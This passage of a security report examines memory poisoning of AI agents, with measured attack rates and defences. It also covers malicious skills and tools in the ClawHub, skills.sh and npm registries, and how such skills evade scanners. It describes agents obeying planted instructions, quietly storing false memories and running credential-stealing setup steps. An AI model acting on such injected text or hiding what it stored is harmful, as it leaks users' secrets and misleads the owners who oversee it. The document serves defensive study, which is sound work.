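| Conversation: memory used | 42–85% | 0–6% |
| Conversation: end to end | 41–73.9% | 0–1% |
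| Tool use: memory retrieved | 94–98% | 13–18% |
| Tool use: memory used | 60–89% | 6–17% |
| Tool use: end to end | 3–66% | 0–5% |

How much a false memory affects an assistant's behaviour depends mostly on how relevant it is to the user's request. A false memory about where to send exported files does almost nothing when the user asks about something else, but the attacker can wait until the subject comes up.

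The widest range, 3% to 66%, mostly reflects differences in how often the models stored the false memory. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 6.5% of the false memories aimed at its tools when it read the document. But once the system had retrieved such a memory, Sonnet acted on it in 60% of related tasks.

These rates also depend on a capable attacker. Pulipaka and colleagues used one model to refine the wording of the attack and another to criticise it. When they instead hid the instruction in a fake customer review, a cruder method from earlier research, both GPT models stored the memory less than 5% of the time. They also tried 25 attacks by hand on the public websites of ChatGPT and Claude, and 24 worked on each. But they picked those attacks from ones that had already succeeded, so the result confirms that real products are vulnerable but is not a fair estimate of the success rate.

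*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested personal agents directly and reported higher figures. The attacker could send only one email and received no feedback on the outcome. An attack counted as successful if the agent stored a false memory, did not reveal this in its reply, and behaved differently in a later session as a result. The attack succeeded in 87.5% of 56 test cases on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and in 71.4% on Anthropic's Claude Code software kit with Sonnet 4.6. Each case included a later question chosen to bring out the planted memory, so these rates apply only when the subject comes up, and the test did not measure how often that would happen.

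Zhang and colleagues also assume that users rarely inspect their agent's memory or watch its tool calls, which seems fair for most people. A user who reads the memory files has a real chance of spotting the false entry, at least while the files are short.

### What a fuller memory does to the attack

Many early experiments began with an empty memory, which favours the attacker. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) measured the size of this advantage on a hospital-records agent whose memory all the staff share. The attacker, an ordinary user, sends ordinary-looking queries that get the agent to remember that one patient's data is now stored under another patient's number. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 52.94% on Llama-3.1-8B. With six legitimate memories already in place, two of them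 about the same patient, the rates fell to 6.67% and 0%.

The agent used three past examples at a time, so genuine entries could take places that false ones would have filled. The genuine entries also gave the model correct examples to follow. Both models were small and already old when the paper appeared, and the experiment used only one pair of patients, so the drop may differ in size for other agents.

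*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested the same question on a larger scale with a newer model, GPT-5.6-Luna. The researchers built 155 sequences of tasks in office work, travel, banking and the messaging app Slack, and ran them with five memory systems. The attacker poisoned one tool result and did nothing more. The researchers recorded the share of later tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted, and the share of sequences in which it did so at least once.

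When all the tasks came from one area of work and the researchers had refined the poison's wording, the agent obeyed the attacker in 9% to 46% of later tasks, depending on the memory system. When they mixed tasks from all four areas and first filled the memory with about 50 ordinary conversations, the rate fell to between 0% and 5.3%. Letta, which had the highest rate of the five memory systems in the first test, fell to zero.

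The attack looks more serious when measured by sequence rather than by task. In one memory system, Memora, the agent obeyed the attacker at least once in 45% of the sequences. A low rate per task is a real obstacle for an advertiser who wants the bias to show up every time someone asks about its product, but a thief who wants a set of bank details needs the attack to work only once.

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) found in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that agents designed to write and retrieve memories more aggressively were easier to exploit. Owners are also likely to find these agents the most helpful.

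### OpenClaw's undifferentiated memory

Telling a false memory from a real one requires a record of where each came from, and early OpenClaw kept none. According to MITRE's *OpenClaw Investigation* (February 9, 2026), the software stored text from web pages, commands from the user and output from third-party skills in the same way, "with no trust levels or expiration".

MITRE connected this to two other weaknesses. The same agent read untrusted material and carried out powerful actions, using one memory for both. It also needed no approval to delete files, use stored passwords or send data out, even when an old, untrusted memory had influenced the decision. Together, these weaknesses meant that a poisoned note could lead directly to damage. MITRE's suggested measures included logging, separating the agent's components, restricting its permissions and "Memory Hardening".

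The finding describes OpenClaw as it was in early February 2026, before the developers added origin labels.

### Labels, signatures, expiry and rollback

A source label lets software give a web page's claims less weight than the owner's. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) tested labels on a small coding assistant, using a false claim that a project had switched databases. When the claim came from the web, it fooled the assistant every time without labels and never with them. But when it came through a trusted tool that had taken in the attacker's text, it inherited the tool's good label and fooled the assistant every time. Only a version that traced the claim to its original source prevented this, and the paper leaves a working implementation to later research. OpenClaw's labels have a similar weakness, since the agent's summary of a web page can carry the owner's label.

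The conditions in that test were artificial, and the labels also led the assistant to reject a true correction because it came from a low-trust source. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) points out that the usual measure, the share of attacks that succeed, misses such errors; a memory that rejected everything would score perfectly.

Developers can also label outside text as untrusted where the model can see it, and tell the model not to form memories from it. Pulipaka and colleagues found that this cut the storage of false memories from 99.8% to 4.6% on GPT-5.5, but only from 99.4% to 69.6% on GPT-5.4. Another defence, instructions refined through repeated automated testing, held the original attack to 6.2% or less on every model in the conversation tests. When the researchers let the attack adapt to those instructions, the rate on Kimi-K2.6 rose to 64.6%.

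Cryptographic signatures make a label hard to forge. In *SMSR* (2026), a trusted server computes a tag for each entry from its content, the session, the time and a secret key, and the agent ignores entries without a valid tag. An attacker without the key has at most a 1 in 2^256 chance of producing a valid tag for a given entry. This would stop someone who inserts entries into the store from outside. But *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) points out that a signature proves only that an authorised component wrote the entry, not that the entry is true. If an attacker uses a web page or a button to trick the agent into writing a false entry, that entry gets a valid signature because the agent is the authorised component.

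Asking the user is the most direct remedy for Microsoft's case. *PerMIT* (2026) proposes a design in which an untrusted memory can become trusted only after the software shows it to the user and the user confirms it. Someone who expected a summary would have a good chance of noticing a request to remember a company as an authority. But people who confirm ten sensible memories a day may stop reading them.

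The evidence on expiry is thinner. Sunil and colleagues designed a defence in which an entry's trust score decays with age, but they found the cut-off hard to set because too strict a threshold blocked every entry and too loose a one missed subtle attacks. Yang and colleagues didn't test expiry, but they tracked the poison's influence over time. In four of their five memory systems, it was weaker after more than 30 later tasks than in the first ten. In Letta, which supplies a core memory to the model as constant context, it stayed at about 15% throughout. Expiry dates would therefore probably help most with memory that loads every time, but that is also where owners keep the facts they never want the agent to forget. Entries would also have to expire within days to stop a note planted on Monday from being used on Friday.

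Rollback means removing the poison after someone has discovered it. *memorywire* (2026), which proposes a common format for agent memory, reports a test of seven clean-up procedures on a store with 30 planted entries. The score has three parts:

- *E* is how much of the poison the procedure removes.
- *U* is how much useful memory it keeps.
- *R* is how well the store resists the poison coming back.

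The total score is the harmonic mean of *E* and *U*, multiplied by *R*, or 2*EU*/(*E* + *U*) × *R*. Doing nothing makes *E* zero and wiping the store makes *U* zero, so both score zero. Deleting everything from untrusted sources scored highest, at 0.64. It removed four of the five kinds of poison, all except the entries entangled with other memories. A set of content detectors from OWASP's Agent Memory Guard scored 0.036, because they look for signs of injected commands and leaked secrets, and a plausible false fact looks mostly like any other fact.

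The best-performing procedure relies on the source field in *memorywire*, whose developers therefore have a stake in the result. But the gap is large, which is a practical reason to record sources even when labels fail to prevent an attack. An owner who learns in June that a website was malicious can use those records to find what the agent took from it in March.

Finding every copy is harder. In the MemoryDojo experiments, agents that retrieved a poisoned memory often wrote new notes that contained it. With refined wording and the memory system A-MEM, about 63% of the sessions that retrieved poisoned memories retrieved at least one of these copies, which would have remained after the original entry was deleted. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* cites earlier research that describes proving that nothing remains, known as verified forgetting, as an open problem. Researchers have given repair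 little attention. Of the 452 safeguards that Truong-Le and colleagues counted in the literature, 14 repair a compromised system and two support recovery after an incident.

### How ATLAS and OWASP classify the case

Microsoft classified the click in its case as User Execution: Malicious Link (T1204.001) in ATT&CK, the prompt as LLM Prompt Injection (T0051) in ATLAS, and the stored memory as AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory (T0080.000), also in ATLAS. The case fits under Memory and Context Poisoning (ASI06) in OWASP's agentic list.

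The ATLAS memory entry fits the outcome well. According to PromptRiskDB's copy from May 2026, it covers memories that promote an attacker's hidden agenda as well as those that leak data, so it includes advertising. That copy lists the entry's maturity as "demonstrated", even though Microsoft had reported real attempts three months earlier. MITRE may require a confirmed poisoned memory before it uses the label "realized", or it may not have reviewed the label by then.

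The Persistence tactic fits less well, because ATLAS release 2026.07 still describes it in terms of access to a system (MITRE, 2026). Its examples of what attackers leave behind are poisoned training data and manipulated models. A company that has planted a preference has no such access, only influence over what the assistant recommends.

The memory entry has no place to record who wrote the memory. It lists direct and indirect prompt injection as the ways attackers plant memories, but Microsoft's case doesn't fit either exactly, because the user submits the attacker's words, probably without having read them. The entry also doesn't distinguish between a model that saves its own memories and a separate program that saves them, although this choice changed the storage rate by 50 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. An owner needs to know which design a product uses, because a warning in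 the assistant's instructions may never reach a separate program.

False experiences fit MITRE's wording even less well. Its parent entry describes adding "instructions or preferences" to memory, and a record of a task that supposedly went well is neither. OWASP's broader category covers both *MemoryGraft* and the "Summarize with AI" buttons, but it doesn't distinguish between them, although a filter for suspicious commands might catch the buttons and would probably miss the false records.

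Delay is easier to record in ATLAS than in OWASP's list because an analyst can add the ATLAS technique number for an injection triggered by a later event. But neither T0080.000 nor ASI06 indicates whether the poisoned memory took effect the next morning or three months later, when a question about invoices triggered it. The length of the delay affects how far back an investigator has to search the logs.

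The memory entry also assumes that each user has a separate store, which PromptRiskDB's copy calls a "user-specific database". ATLAS mentions harm to several users under the neighbouring sub-technique for conversations, *Thread*, which notes that poisoning a shared thread may affect everyone who uses it. The hospital agent's memory was also shared, so one member of staff could plant a false link between two patients and a colleague could later act on it. A team that took the memory entry literally might check only the memories of the person who received the wrong record and miss what everyone else had written to the same store.

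## Malicious skills planted in a public registry

When an agent's owner installs a malicious skill, the agent loads the attacker's text as instructions, so the attacker doesn't have to wait for the agent to read a poisoned web page. Security researchers demonstrated this on January 26, 2026, with a poisoned skill on ClawdHub, as OpenClaw's registry was then called. A malicious prompt inside the skill let them run arbitrary code on the computer of anyone who used it. MITRE records the demonstration as ATLAS case study AML.CS0049.

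The researchers also exploited flaws in the registry's API to make the skill look trustworthy. MITRE reports more than 4,000 downloads within an hour but doesn't say how many came from real people. The popularity was part of the deception, so the figure is a poor guide to how many users ran the skill, and a high download count on the registry was no reason to trust a skill.

### ClawHavoc

The first malicious skill from a real attacker appeared the next day, according to *ClawHavoc*, a report by Antiy CERT, the emergency response team of a Chinese antivirus company. Three more had appeared by January 29. On January 31, seven attackers released 386 malicious skills, 354 of them through a single account. Publishing a skill required only a text file of instructions and a week-old GitHub account, according to Snyk, which sells security tools for software developers.

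Oren Yomtov, a researcher at the security company Koi, used an OpenClaw agent to help audit all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub, and checked every finding himself. Koi (2026) reported 341 malicious skills, 335 of them apparently from one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. OpenSourceMalware found the same campaign separately, and the group's Paul McCarty told The Hacker News (2026) that all the campaign's skills used the same control server. This supports attributing them to a single operation, even though it used several accounts.

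The skills offered things OpenClaw's early users were likely to want. By Koi's count, 111 were cryptocurrency tools and 57 were YouTube utilities. Another 29 used misspellings or variants of ClawHub's name, and 28 were advertised as tools for keeping the user's software up to date.

Most of the malicious skills came with professional-looking documentation, which Antiy CERT describes as 500 to 700 lines long and probably written by AI. A "Prerequisites" section gave instructions to install a helper program before using the skill. On Windows, this program was a trojan that recorded keystrokes. On a Mac, the instructions led to Atomic macOS Stealer, malware that criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It copies saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets, Telegram sessions and the keys that developers use to log in to other computers.

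The trick worked because real skills often need setup. VirusTotal (2026), Google's service for checking suspicious files, says many skills have setup steps that "users are trained to trust". Antiy CERT adds that engineers who would be wary of an email attachment tend to be less careful with other developers' tools. Snyk compares the setup step to the scripts that run automatically after someone installs an ordinary software package, which attackers have long abused. Unlike those scripts, a setup step has no effect until a person or an agent follows it.

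Accounts differ on who followed the instructions. Koi describes a user following them, and Antiy CERT says the attackers avoided having OpenClaw trigger the download and deceived the person instead. The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system* says the skills told the agent to download and run the malware. Both probably happened. The owner and the agent can read the same file, and an agent that can run commands may carry out the setup without asking. Warning people about pasting unfamiliar commands would help only when a person follows the instructions.

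The six malicious skills outside the main campaign used other methods. Three offered a fake authentication program. Two worked as advertised but also opened a backdoor during an ordinary search, which gave the attacker continuing control of the computer. The last was a weather tool that sent out the file where OpenClaw kept its access keys.

ClawHavoc was mostly theft, so the attackers had little need for persistence. But deleting the skill neither removes a program the owner has already installed nor makes stolen passwords useless. Antiy CERT tells victims to change every password and key connected to OpenClaw. Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) adds that a stolen browser session can give attackers access to a victim's cloud services without a new login check.

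### Why the counts differ

Koi's count of 341 malicious skills more than doubled in two weeks as it kept scanning the growing registry. Crowdfund Insider's *Regtech SlowMist Exposes Supply Chain Threats in ClawHub's AI Plugin Ecosystem* reports that SlowMist, a blockchain security company, issued alerts covering 472 skills. Antiy CERT counted 1,184 malicious packages, including those already removed from ClawHub, and found that two accounts had uploaded 90% of the total.

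*Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues) examined 3,984 skills from several marketplaces and confirmed malicious payloads in 76 (1.9%). It also found at least one critical security problem in 13.4% of the skills, but a badly written skill can have a critical flaw without its author meaning any harm. Quoting 13.4% as the share of malicious skills would overstate the confirmed share by a factor of about seven.

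Later surveys were much larger. The antivirus company ESET had scanned almost 900,000 skills by May 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Thousands of malicious AI skills found capable of stealing data, running malware* (2026). In October, VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) covered 35,878 skills that people had submitted to the service.

| Source | Date (2026) | Malicious | Examined | Share |
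|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, all skills on ClawHub | February 1 | 341 | 2,857 | 12% |
| Antiy CERT, all packages ever on ClawHub | February 5 | 1,184 | not given | not given |
| Koi, ClawHub again | February 16 | 824 | over 10,700 | under 8% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, several marketplaces | early 2026 | 76 | 3,984 | 2% |
| ESET, in Help Net Security | May | over 3,000 | almost 900,000 | 0.3% |
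| VirusTotal, submitted skills | October | 6,637 | 35,878 | 18% |

VirusTotal's share is so high probably because people send it files they already suspect. ESET's share is perhaps the closest to what a user would encounter across all sources of skills, although it depends on what ESET's scanner can recognise. Between March and May, ESET's count of malicious skills rose fivefold, from about 600, while their share of the skills it had scanned fell from about 1% to 0.3%, so either number alone would be misleading. In November, Acronis, another security company, reported more than 575 malicious OpenClaw skills. That is fewer than Antiy CERT found in February, so the two companies evidently counted different things.

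OpenSourceMalware counted almost 7,000 downloads for one account's 353 skills, some of which were among the most downloaded on ClawHub. Antiy CERT found another 60 malicious packages still available after the first clean-up, with 14,285 downloads in total. None of these figures is a count of victims, and the download counts may be inflated. The January demonstration had just shown how to make a skill on ClawHub look popular, and the attackers had a clear motive to do the same.

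### A formal model of the supply chain

*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how a skill gets from its author to a running agent. The model has four kinds of participant: authors, registries, the developers or agents that install skills, and the environments where skills run. After an author publishes a skill in a registry, the skill goes through five phases on the user's side.

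| Phase | What happens | Attacks in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Install | The user fetches the skill from a registry | Typosquatting, namespace squatting, dependency confusion |
| Load | The agent's software reads the skill and shows its description to the model | Prompt injection |
| Configure | The user or agent supplies keys, addresses and permissions | Prompt injection, privilege escalation |
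| Execute | The skill runs with the agent's tools | Prompt injection, privilege escalation, data theft |
| Persist | The skill writes logs, files or other lasting state | Data theft |

The three attacks on installation all involve names. In typosquatting, the attacker uses a near-misspelling of a popular skill's name. Koi's audit included 29 skills that used near-misspellings of ClawHub's name. In namespace squatting, the attacker claims a name that people would expect a well-known organisation to own. In dependency confusion, the attacker gives a public skill the same name as a company's private one, so that the company's software fetches the public skill instead.

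Bhardwaj also distinguishes four attackers: a malicious author, someone who has taken over a registry, someone who poisons a component that other skills depend on, and an insider. Malicious authors carried out ClawHavoc and needed no special access. An attack in one phase can continue into later ones, so a misspelled name at installation can lead to data theft when the skill runs.

The classification has two gaps that matter for persistence and for ClawHavoc. Bhardwaj mentions the poisoning of stored state as a danger in the last phase, but the only attack assigned to that phase is data theft, and none of the six attack classes covers a skill that writes a false instruction into an agent's memory. The "Prerequisites" trick doesn't fit well either, at least when a person falls for it, because Bhardwaj defines prompt injection as content that manipulates the agent's language model.

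### What the model proves

The first theorem is about the strongest possible attacker. Dolev and Yao devised a standard model for studying security protocols, in which the attacker controls every message on a network. Bhardwaj replaces the network with the supply chain and the messages with skill packages. Bhardwaj's attacker can intercept, insert, alter or block a package, write new skills with false descriptions, and change entries in a registry, but cannot forge a digital signature without the key.

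The theorem is that this attacker can reproduce the effects of any other attacker in the model. The proof matches each action another attacker might perform with one of the six powers. A defence that withstands the strongest attacker therefore withstands all the others, which is useful for choosing what to test a defence against. But the proof covers only actions that the model describes, and these don't include persuading a person to run a program outside the agent.

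The second theorem concerns checking a skill before it runs. The model has eight kinds of resource, including files, the network and the command line, and four levels of access to each, from lowest to highest (none, read, write and admin). For each resource *r*, *D*(*r*) is the access the skill declares it needs. The checking program, SkillFortify, estimates the access needed, *I*(*r*), from the skill's text and code, and deliberately errs on the high side. It reports a violation wherever *I*(*r*) is higher than *D*(*r*).

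Suppose SkillFortify finds no violation, and the skill uses resource *r* at level *a* when it runs. SkillFortify's estimate *I*(*r*) is never too low, so *a* ≤ *I*(*r*). Since it found no violation, the estimate is no higher than the declared level, so *I*(*r*) ≤ *D*(*r*). Therefore *a* ≤ *D*(*r*), which means the skill never uses a resource at a higher level than it declared.

An honest weather skill might declare that it only reads from the network. The malicious weather tool also read a file of access keys and sent it over the network, so SkillFortify should infer read access to files and write access to the network, both above the declared level.

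But the guarantee only concerns what a skill declares, and ClawHub didn't require skills to declare anything. The same weather tool would pass if its author had declared that it reads files and writes to the network, as many legitimate skills do. An owner would still have to decide whether a weather tool needs those permissions.

The argument also depends on the estimate never being too low. SkillFortify makes this estimate by looking for recognisable signs, such as web addresses, commands and words for file operations. Bhardwaj acknowledges that this list is necessarily incomplete, and that skills which build a command or address while running may escape the analysis. A harmful request in ordinary prose could also escape if its wording matches none of the signs. English instructions don't determine exactly what a language model can do, as program text does for the flight software that engineers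 analyse with the same mathematical method.

Both the attacker theorem and Bhardwaj's plans for controlling skills as they run assume a perfect sandbox, which no skill can escape unless someone has given it the means. This first version of SkillFortify doesn't include such a sandbox. Bhardwaj describes skills on OpenClaw as running with all of the agent's privileges.

Another theorem covers skills that depend on other skills. SkillFortify treats the choice of versions as a logic problem, with a true-or-false variable for each version of each skill. An installation can include at most one version of each skill, must include everything those versions depend on, and cannot include known conflicts or any version that needs more access than the owner permits. Bhardwaj proves that the problem has a solution exactly when a secure installation exists. "Secure" here means only that the installation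 follows these rules, so it could still include a malicious skill that declares it needs little access.

Bhardwaj tested SkillFortify on 270 malicious and 270 harmless skills. It raised no false alarms, and its overall score implies that it missed about 20 of the malicious ones. Bhardwaj also reports that tracing how information moves through a skill caught nothing that simple pattern matching had missed. So the tool's performance came from pattern matching, which many ordinary scanners also use.

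### How well scanning works

ClawHub first responded to the campaign by adding a reporting button. According to Antiy CERT, the registry automatically hid a skill once three users had reported it, which helps only after somebody has noticed a problem. Koi's tool, Clawdex, checks skills against a list of known malicious ones, but users install it as a skill from ClawHub, where Koi had found fake security scanners among the malicious skills by mid-February.

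ClawHub then began scanning skills automatically with VirusTotal and a second tool, ClawScan, and blocking downloads of any they flagged. Between February and May 2026, Unit 42 found five malicious skills that neither tool had blocked, two of which installed password-stealing malware on Macs. After Unit 42 reported the skills, OpenClaw deleted all five and banned their publishers' accounts. Five is a small number for a registry of that size, but it counts only the skills that one team found.

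VirusTotal's October analysis found no malicious code in 62% of the 6,637 malicious skills. The harmful part was an instruction in plain language, which traditional scanners miss because they look for dangerous programs. In one case, a skill for looking up World Health Organization statistics made the agent report a false figure for malaria.

In the same analysis, only 90 of the malicious skills (1.4%) hid the instruction from someone reading the file in the usual way, although VirusTotal calls this a lower bound. In most of the others, a person who opened the files could have seen the harmful text but might not have recognised it as harmful, since many such instructions look like routine maintenance. VirusTotal recommends reading the raw file rather than the formatted page.

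Researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology tested how well scanners detect disguised malicious skills. They changed the appearance of 1,613 real malicious skills without changing what the skills did, according to Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners* (2026). One form of disguise got past every scanner more than 90% of the time. Another got past most scanners that rely on fixed rules more than 80% of the time, and past one that combined rules with a language model 96% of the time.

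The researchers chose skills that at least one scanner had already flagged, to test whether disguising them would prevent detection. The results therefore don't show how many undisguised malicious skills scanners miss, but they do suggest that a clean scan is weak evidence of safety when an attacker has made some effort to disguise a skill. Bhardwaj cites similar findings from another team, which used a language model to write 1,300 malicious tools and add malicious behaviour to 5,727 real ones. VirusTotal missed most of them.

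The Hong Kong team also built a detector, SkillDetonate, that runs a skill in a sandbox and monitors what it does. A skill that steals passwords has to read them and send them somewhere, even if its files look innocent. SkillDetonate caught 97% of the attacks in an artificial test set and wrongly flagged about 2% of harmless skills. It caught 87% of real malicious skills, and disguising the skills made little difference to detection.

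Whether a 2% false alarm rate is low depends on how common malicious skills are. If SkillDetonate had performed equally well on the ClawHub of February 1, it would have caught about 297 of the 341 malicious skills and wrongly flagged about 50 harmless ones. On ESET's almost 900,000 skills, it would have caught roughly 2,600 and wrongly flagged about 18,000, which is about seven false alarms for every real detection. An owner who checks a few skills before installing them could tolerate that, but a registry would need a lot of staff to review the flagged skills.

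Monitoring behaviour probably works less well against some of the attacks that VirusTotal found. The false malaria figure only has to appear in the agent's answer, so the attack needs no stolen file or suspicious connection. A sandbox may also miss a setup step that a person has to carry out.

### Software, data or a prompt?

Much of the difficulty comes from what a skill is. Bhardwaj treats it as a software package with a name, a version, contents and a list of permissions, as does Snyk in its comparison with ordinary package registries. This is accurate for the skills that carried a backdoor in their code, and the usual remedies of signatures, malware scans and publisher checks apply to them.

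Antiy CERT named its malware category "PolySkill" because a skill combines code, data, settings and descriptions, and can control OpenClaw and deceive the user. It admits that antivirus products tended to skip text files that weren't scripts, on the assumption that text is harmless. Google Cloud similarly argues that defenders have to widen their definition of a malicious file to include agent instructions and settings.

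A text file is only data while it sits in a folder, but it becomes a prompt once OpenClaw puts it into the model's context. Unit 42 notes that a malicious skill needs no software flaw, because installing it gives it the agent's own authority. A whole skill therefore can't be classified as just software, data or prompt. It is more useful to identify which part did the harm and who or what acted on it, since that also determines which entry to use in each framework.

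| Harmful part | Who or what acts on it | ATLAS | ATT&CK | OWASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A setup step in the documentation | The owner | AI Supply Chain Compromise (T0010), User Execution (T0011) | User Execution (T1204) | ASI04 |
| A script inside the skill | The computer, when the agent uses the skill | T0010, Poisoned AI Agent Tool (T0011.002) | Supply Chain Compromise (T1195) | ASI04 |
| An instruction in plain language | The model | T0010, T0011.002, LLM Prompt Injection (T0051) | The prompt injection entry added in version 20 | ASI04, with ASI01 if it diverts the agent from its task |
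| A note that the skill leaves in memory | The model, in later sessions | AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory (T0080.000) | Stored Data Manipulation (T1565.001) | ASI06 |

For ClawHavoc as a whole, ATLAS should also record Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool (T0104), since the attackers uploaded the skills themselves. It should add Reputation Inflation as well for the January demonstration. ClawHavoc was a real attack, so it could justify the maturity label "realized".

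MITRE's OpenClaw table of February 9, 2026 lists skills in more than one place. They appear under AI Supply Chain Compromise: AI Software, labelled "realized", because they run with the agent's full privileges and can write directly to its memory. The table also lists instructions from third-party skills as an example of prompt injection, labelled "demonstrated". Both entries are reasonable, but a reader who looked up only the second could conclude that nobody had yet used a malicious skill in a real attack, even though Koi had found hundreds of malicious skills a week before the table's date.

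Antiy CERT classified the campaign in ATT&CK as Supply Chain Compromise (T1195). This describes the route reasonably well, but the technique covers tampering with a product before it reaches the victim. The ClawHavoc attackers instead published their own skills, most of which relied on the agent's owner to run a second program. User Execution describes that step better, and its sub-technique Malicious Copy and Paste (T1204.004) is close to what happened on Macs. A team that recorded only T1195 might tighten its rules for approving skills but never warn its staff about setup instructions.

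OWASP's supply chain category, ASI04, covers the attack whether the owner, the computer or the model carries out the harmful step, but only until something enters the agent's memory.

VirusTotal found skills that told the agent to save instructions to its memory or configuration files, where they could keep working after the owner had removed the skill. One posed as a tool for checking those same memory files. VirusTotal gives no total for such skills because legitimate skills mention memory files too, and it couldn't reliably distinguish the two with its rules. It recommends preventing skills from changing these files without the owner's explicit approval.

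## Skills and tools that turn malicious after approval

The ClawHavoc skills were already malicious when they were uploaded, so a careful reader or a good scanner could have caught them. In July 2026, an attacker instead put harmless skills on skills.sh, a public registry owned by the cloud company Vercel, and made them malicious six days later under the same names. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs the campaign almost day by day.

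### Six clean days on skills.sh

On July 2 the attacker copied the entire source code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, into a GitHub account with nearly the same name as the real project's. The copy included the skills that come with Paperclip, and by July 5 skills.sh was listing the copied skills. Their files were identical to the originals, so anyone who reviewed them that week would have found nothing wrong.

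On July 6 the attacker added malicious code to the copied program but did not change the skills. On July 11 the attacker changed the skills by adding the same setup document in seven places. The document presented the attacker's copy as the only supported way to install Paperclip, warned agents against using the genuine package, and included a step that fetched and ran a program from the attacker's server. That program searched more than 100 places where developers keep passwords and keys, and sent the attacker whatever it found.

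The main file of each skill still described an ordinary task. The attacker exploited the fact that skills are often split into several files, which the agent loads only when it needs them. An agent would open the setup document only when it had to install or start Paperclip. Some of the skills contained no harmful commands and referred the agent to another skill, which led to the document. A reviewer who read only one skill's main file would have missed the attack.

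The same attacker also uploaded two packages with a similar password stealer to PyPI, the main public registry for Python software, on July 13 and July 20. Outside researchers caught the first in under two hours and the second within one. The malicious skills stayed up for 22 days and spent some of that time on their registry's trending list. The packages were probably caught sooner because more people watch new uploads to PyPI and because the packages contained the stealer itself, while the skills contained only directions for fetching it.

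### What 1.7 million installs means

By August 2, the install counters for this family of skills totaled more than 1.7 million. Zenity Labs stresses that this is not a count of users and says it doesn't know how many victims there were.

The total overstates the number of installations, probably by a factor of about six. On July 11 the trending list showed 7,800 installs for the leading skill and 46,600 for all six skills on the list, just under six times as many, so the six counters must have been almost equal. Later, individual skills stood at nearly 300,000 installs each, again about a sixth of the total. The simplest explanation is that most people installed the whole set at once and the registry counted each installation about six times. That would leave roughly 300,000 installations, including repeats by the same person and installations by automated systems. Some may also have been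 fake. One skill already had 2,264 installs on July 5, three days after the attacker made the copy. Zenity Labs doesn't suggest that anyone inflated the counters, but the ClawdHub demonstration in January had shown that an attacker could make a skill look popular.

The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* describes attackers who wait for downloads to accumulate before turning the skills malicious. The dates only partly support this. Most of the 1.7 million installs probably came after July 11, so most victims would never have had a clean copy. The harmless week gave the skills a history and some early popularity, which attracted people to the malicious version.

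Zenity has a commercial interest in the subject. It presented the research at the Black Hat conference alongside a new product, which Zenity (2026) describes as a free service that runs skills in a contained environment to see what they do. Still, evidence from outside the company supports much of its account. The Internet Archive has a copy of the trending list, other researchers reported the Python packages, and Vercel and GitHub removed the skills. Nobody has published a count of the machines that ran the stealer.

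### After the takedown

Vercel and GitHub took down the listings and repositories within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity Labs. That stopped new installs from those sources, but the registry can't delete an installed skill, which is a folder on the owner's disk. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* notes that owners have to remove the skills themselves. Zenity Labs adds that copies may survive in other people's repositories and on sites that collect skills from elsewhere.

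Its advice depends on how far the attack got. If the stealer ran, the owner should treat both the agent and the computer as compromised. If the owner only installed the skill, they should investigate, and replace passwords and keys unless they can rule out that the stealer ran. Ruling that out from the disk alone may be hard because the setup step deleted the program after running it, so network logs are a better place to look. Blocking the attacker's domain also helps, since it stops a leftover skill from downloading a program from there.

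### One added line in an email tool

A smaller case from September 2025 involved a tool instead of a skill. ActiveCampaign, which owns the email delivery service Postmark, publishes an MCP server that lets agents send email. An unrelated developer copied that server and published it under the same name on npm, a public registry for JavaScript packages. Koi Security, which later audited ClawHub, reported that 15 versions worked as they should. Version 1.0.16, released on September 17, added one line that sent the developer a hidden copy of every email.

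Neither the agent nor its owner would have noticed much, because the tool still sent the emails the agent asked it to send. According to The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party*, people were downloading the package about 1,500 times a week. SC Media quotes Koi's chief technology officer calling it the first malicious MCP server seen in real use.

Koi describes a tool that had become part of developers' daily work. However, ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), from Thailand's national computer emergency team, dates the first upload to September 15. If that date is right, all 15 clean versions appeared within two days, which is hardly long enough for developers to start using the tool routinely. The malicious line of code is well documented, but the claim that the tool earned trust over a long period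 rests mainly on Koi's account.

The developer has since deleted the package from npm, according to The Hacker News (2025). As on skills.sh, removal prevents new installs but does not affect existing ones. A company that installed version 1.0.16 and has not heard about the problem could still be sending its correspondence to a third party.

### A skill whose files never changed

In both of those cases the attacker changed the package, so comparing the old and new files could have revealed the change. In June 2026 the security company AIR published a test in which that comparison would have shown no difference.

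AIR wrote a skill and presented it as a way to build a landing page with Stitch, a Google design tool. The skill directed the agent to install Stitch's software by following the documentation on a linked website, which AIR owned. At first the link led to the genuine documentation. According to The Hacker News (2026), AIR waited until many people had installed the skill, then put up a different page that had the agent download and run a script. The script only sent AIR the user's email address.

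AIR made the skill look trustworthy by submitting it to a GitHub collection that had 156 skills and about 36,000 stars. The maintainers accepted it after a few days, so it shared the collection's popularity. AIR also advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers. Scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, and those that skills.sh uses, passed the skill because they examined only the files that came with it.

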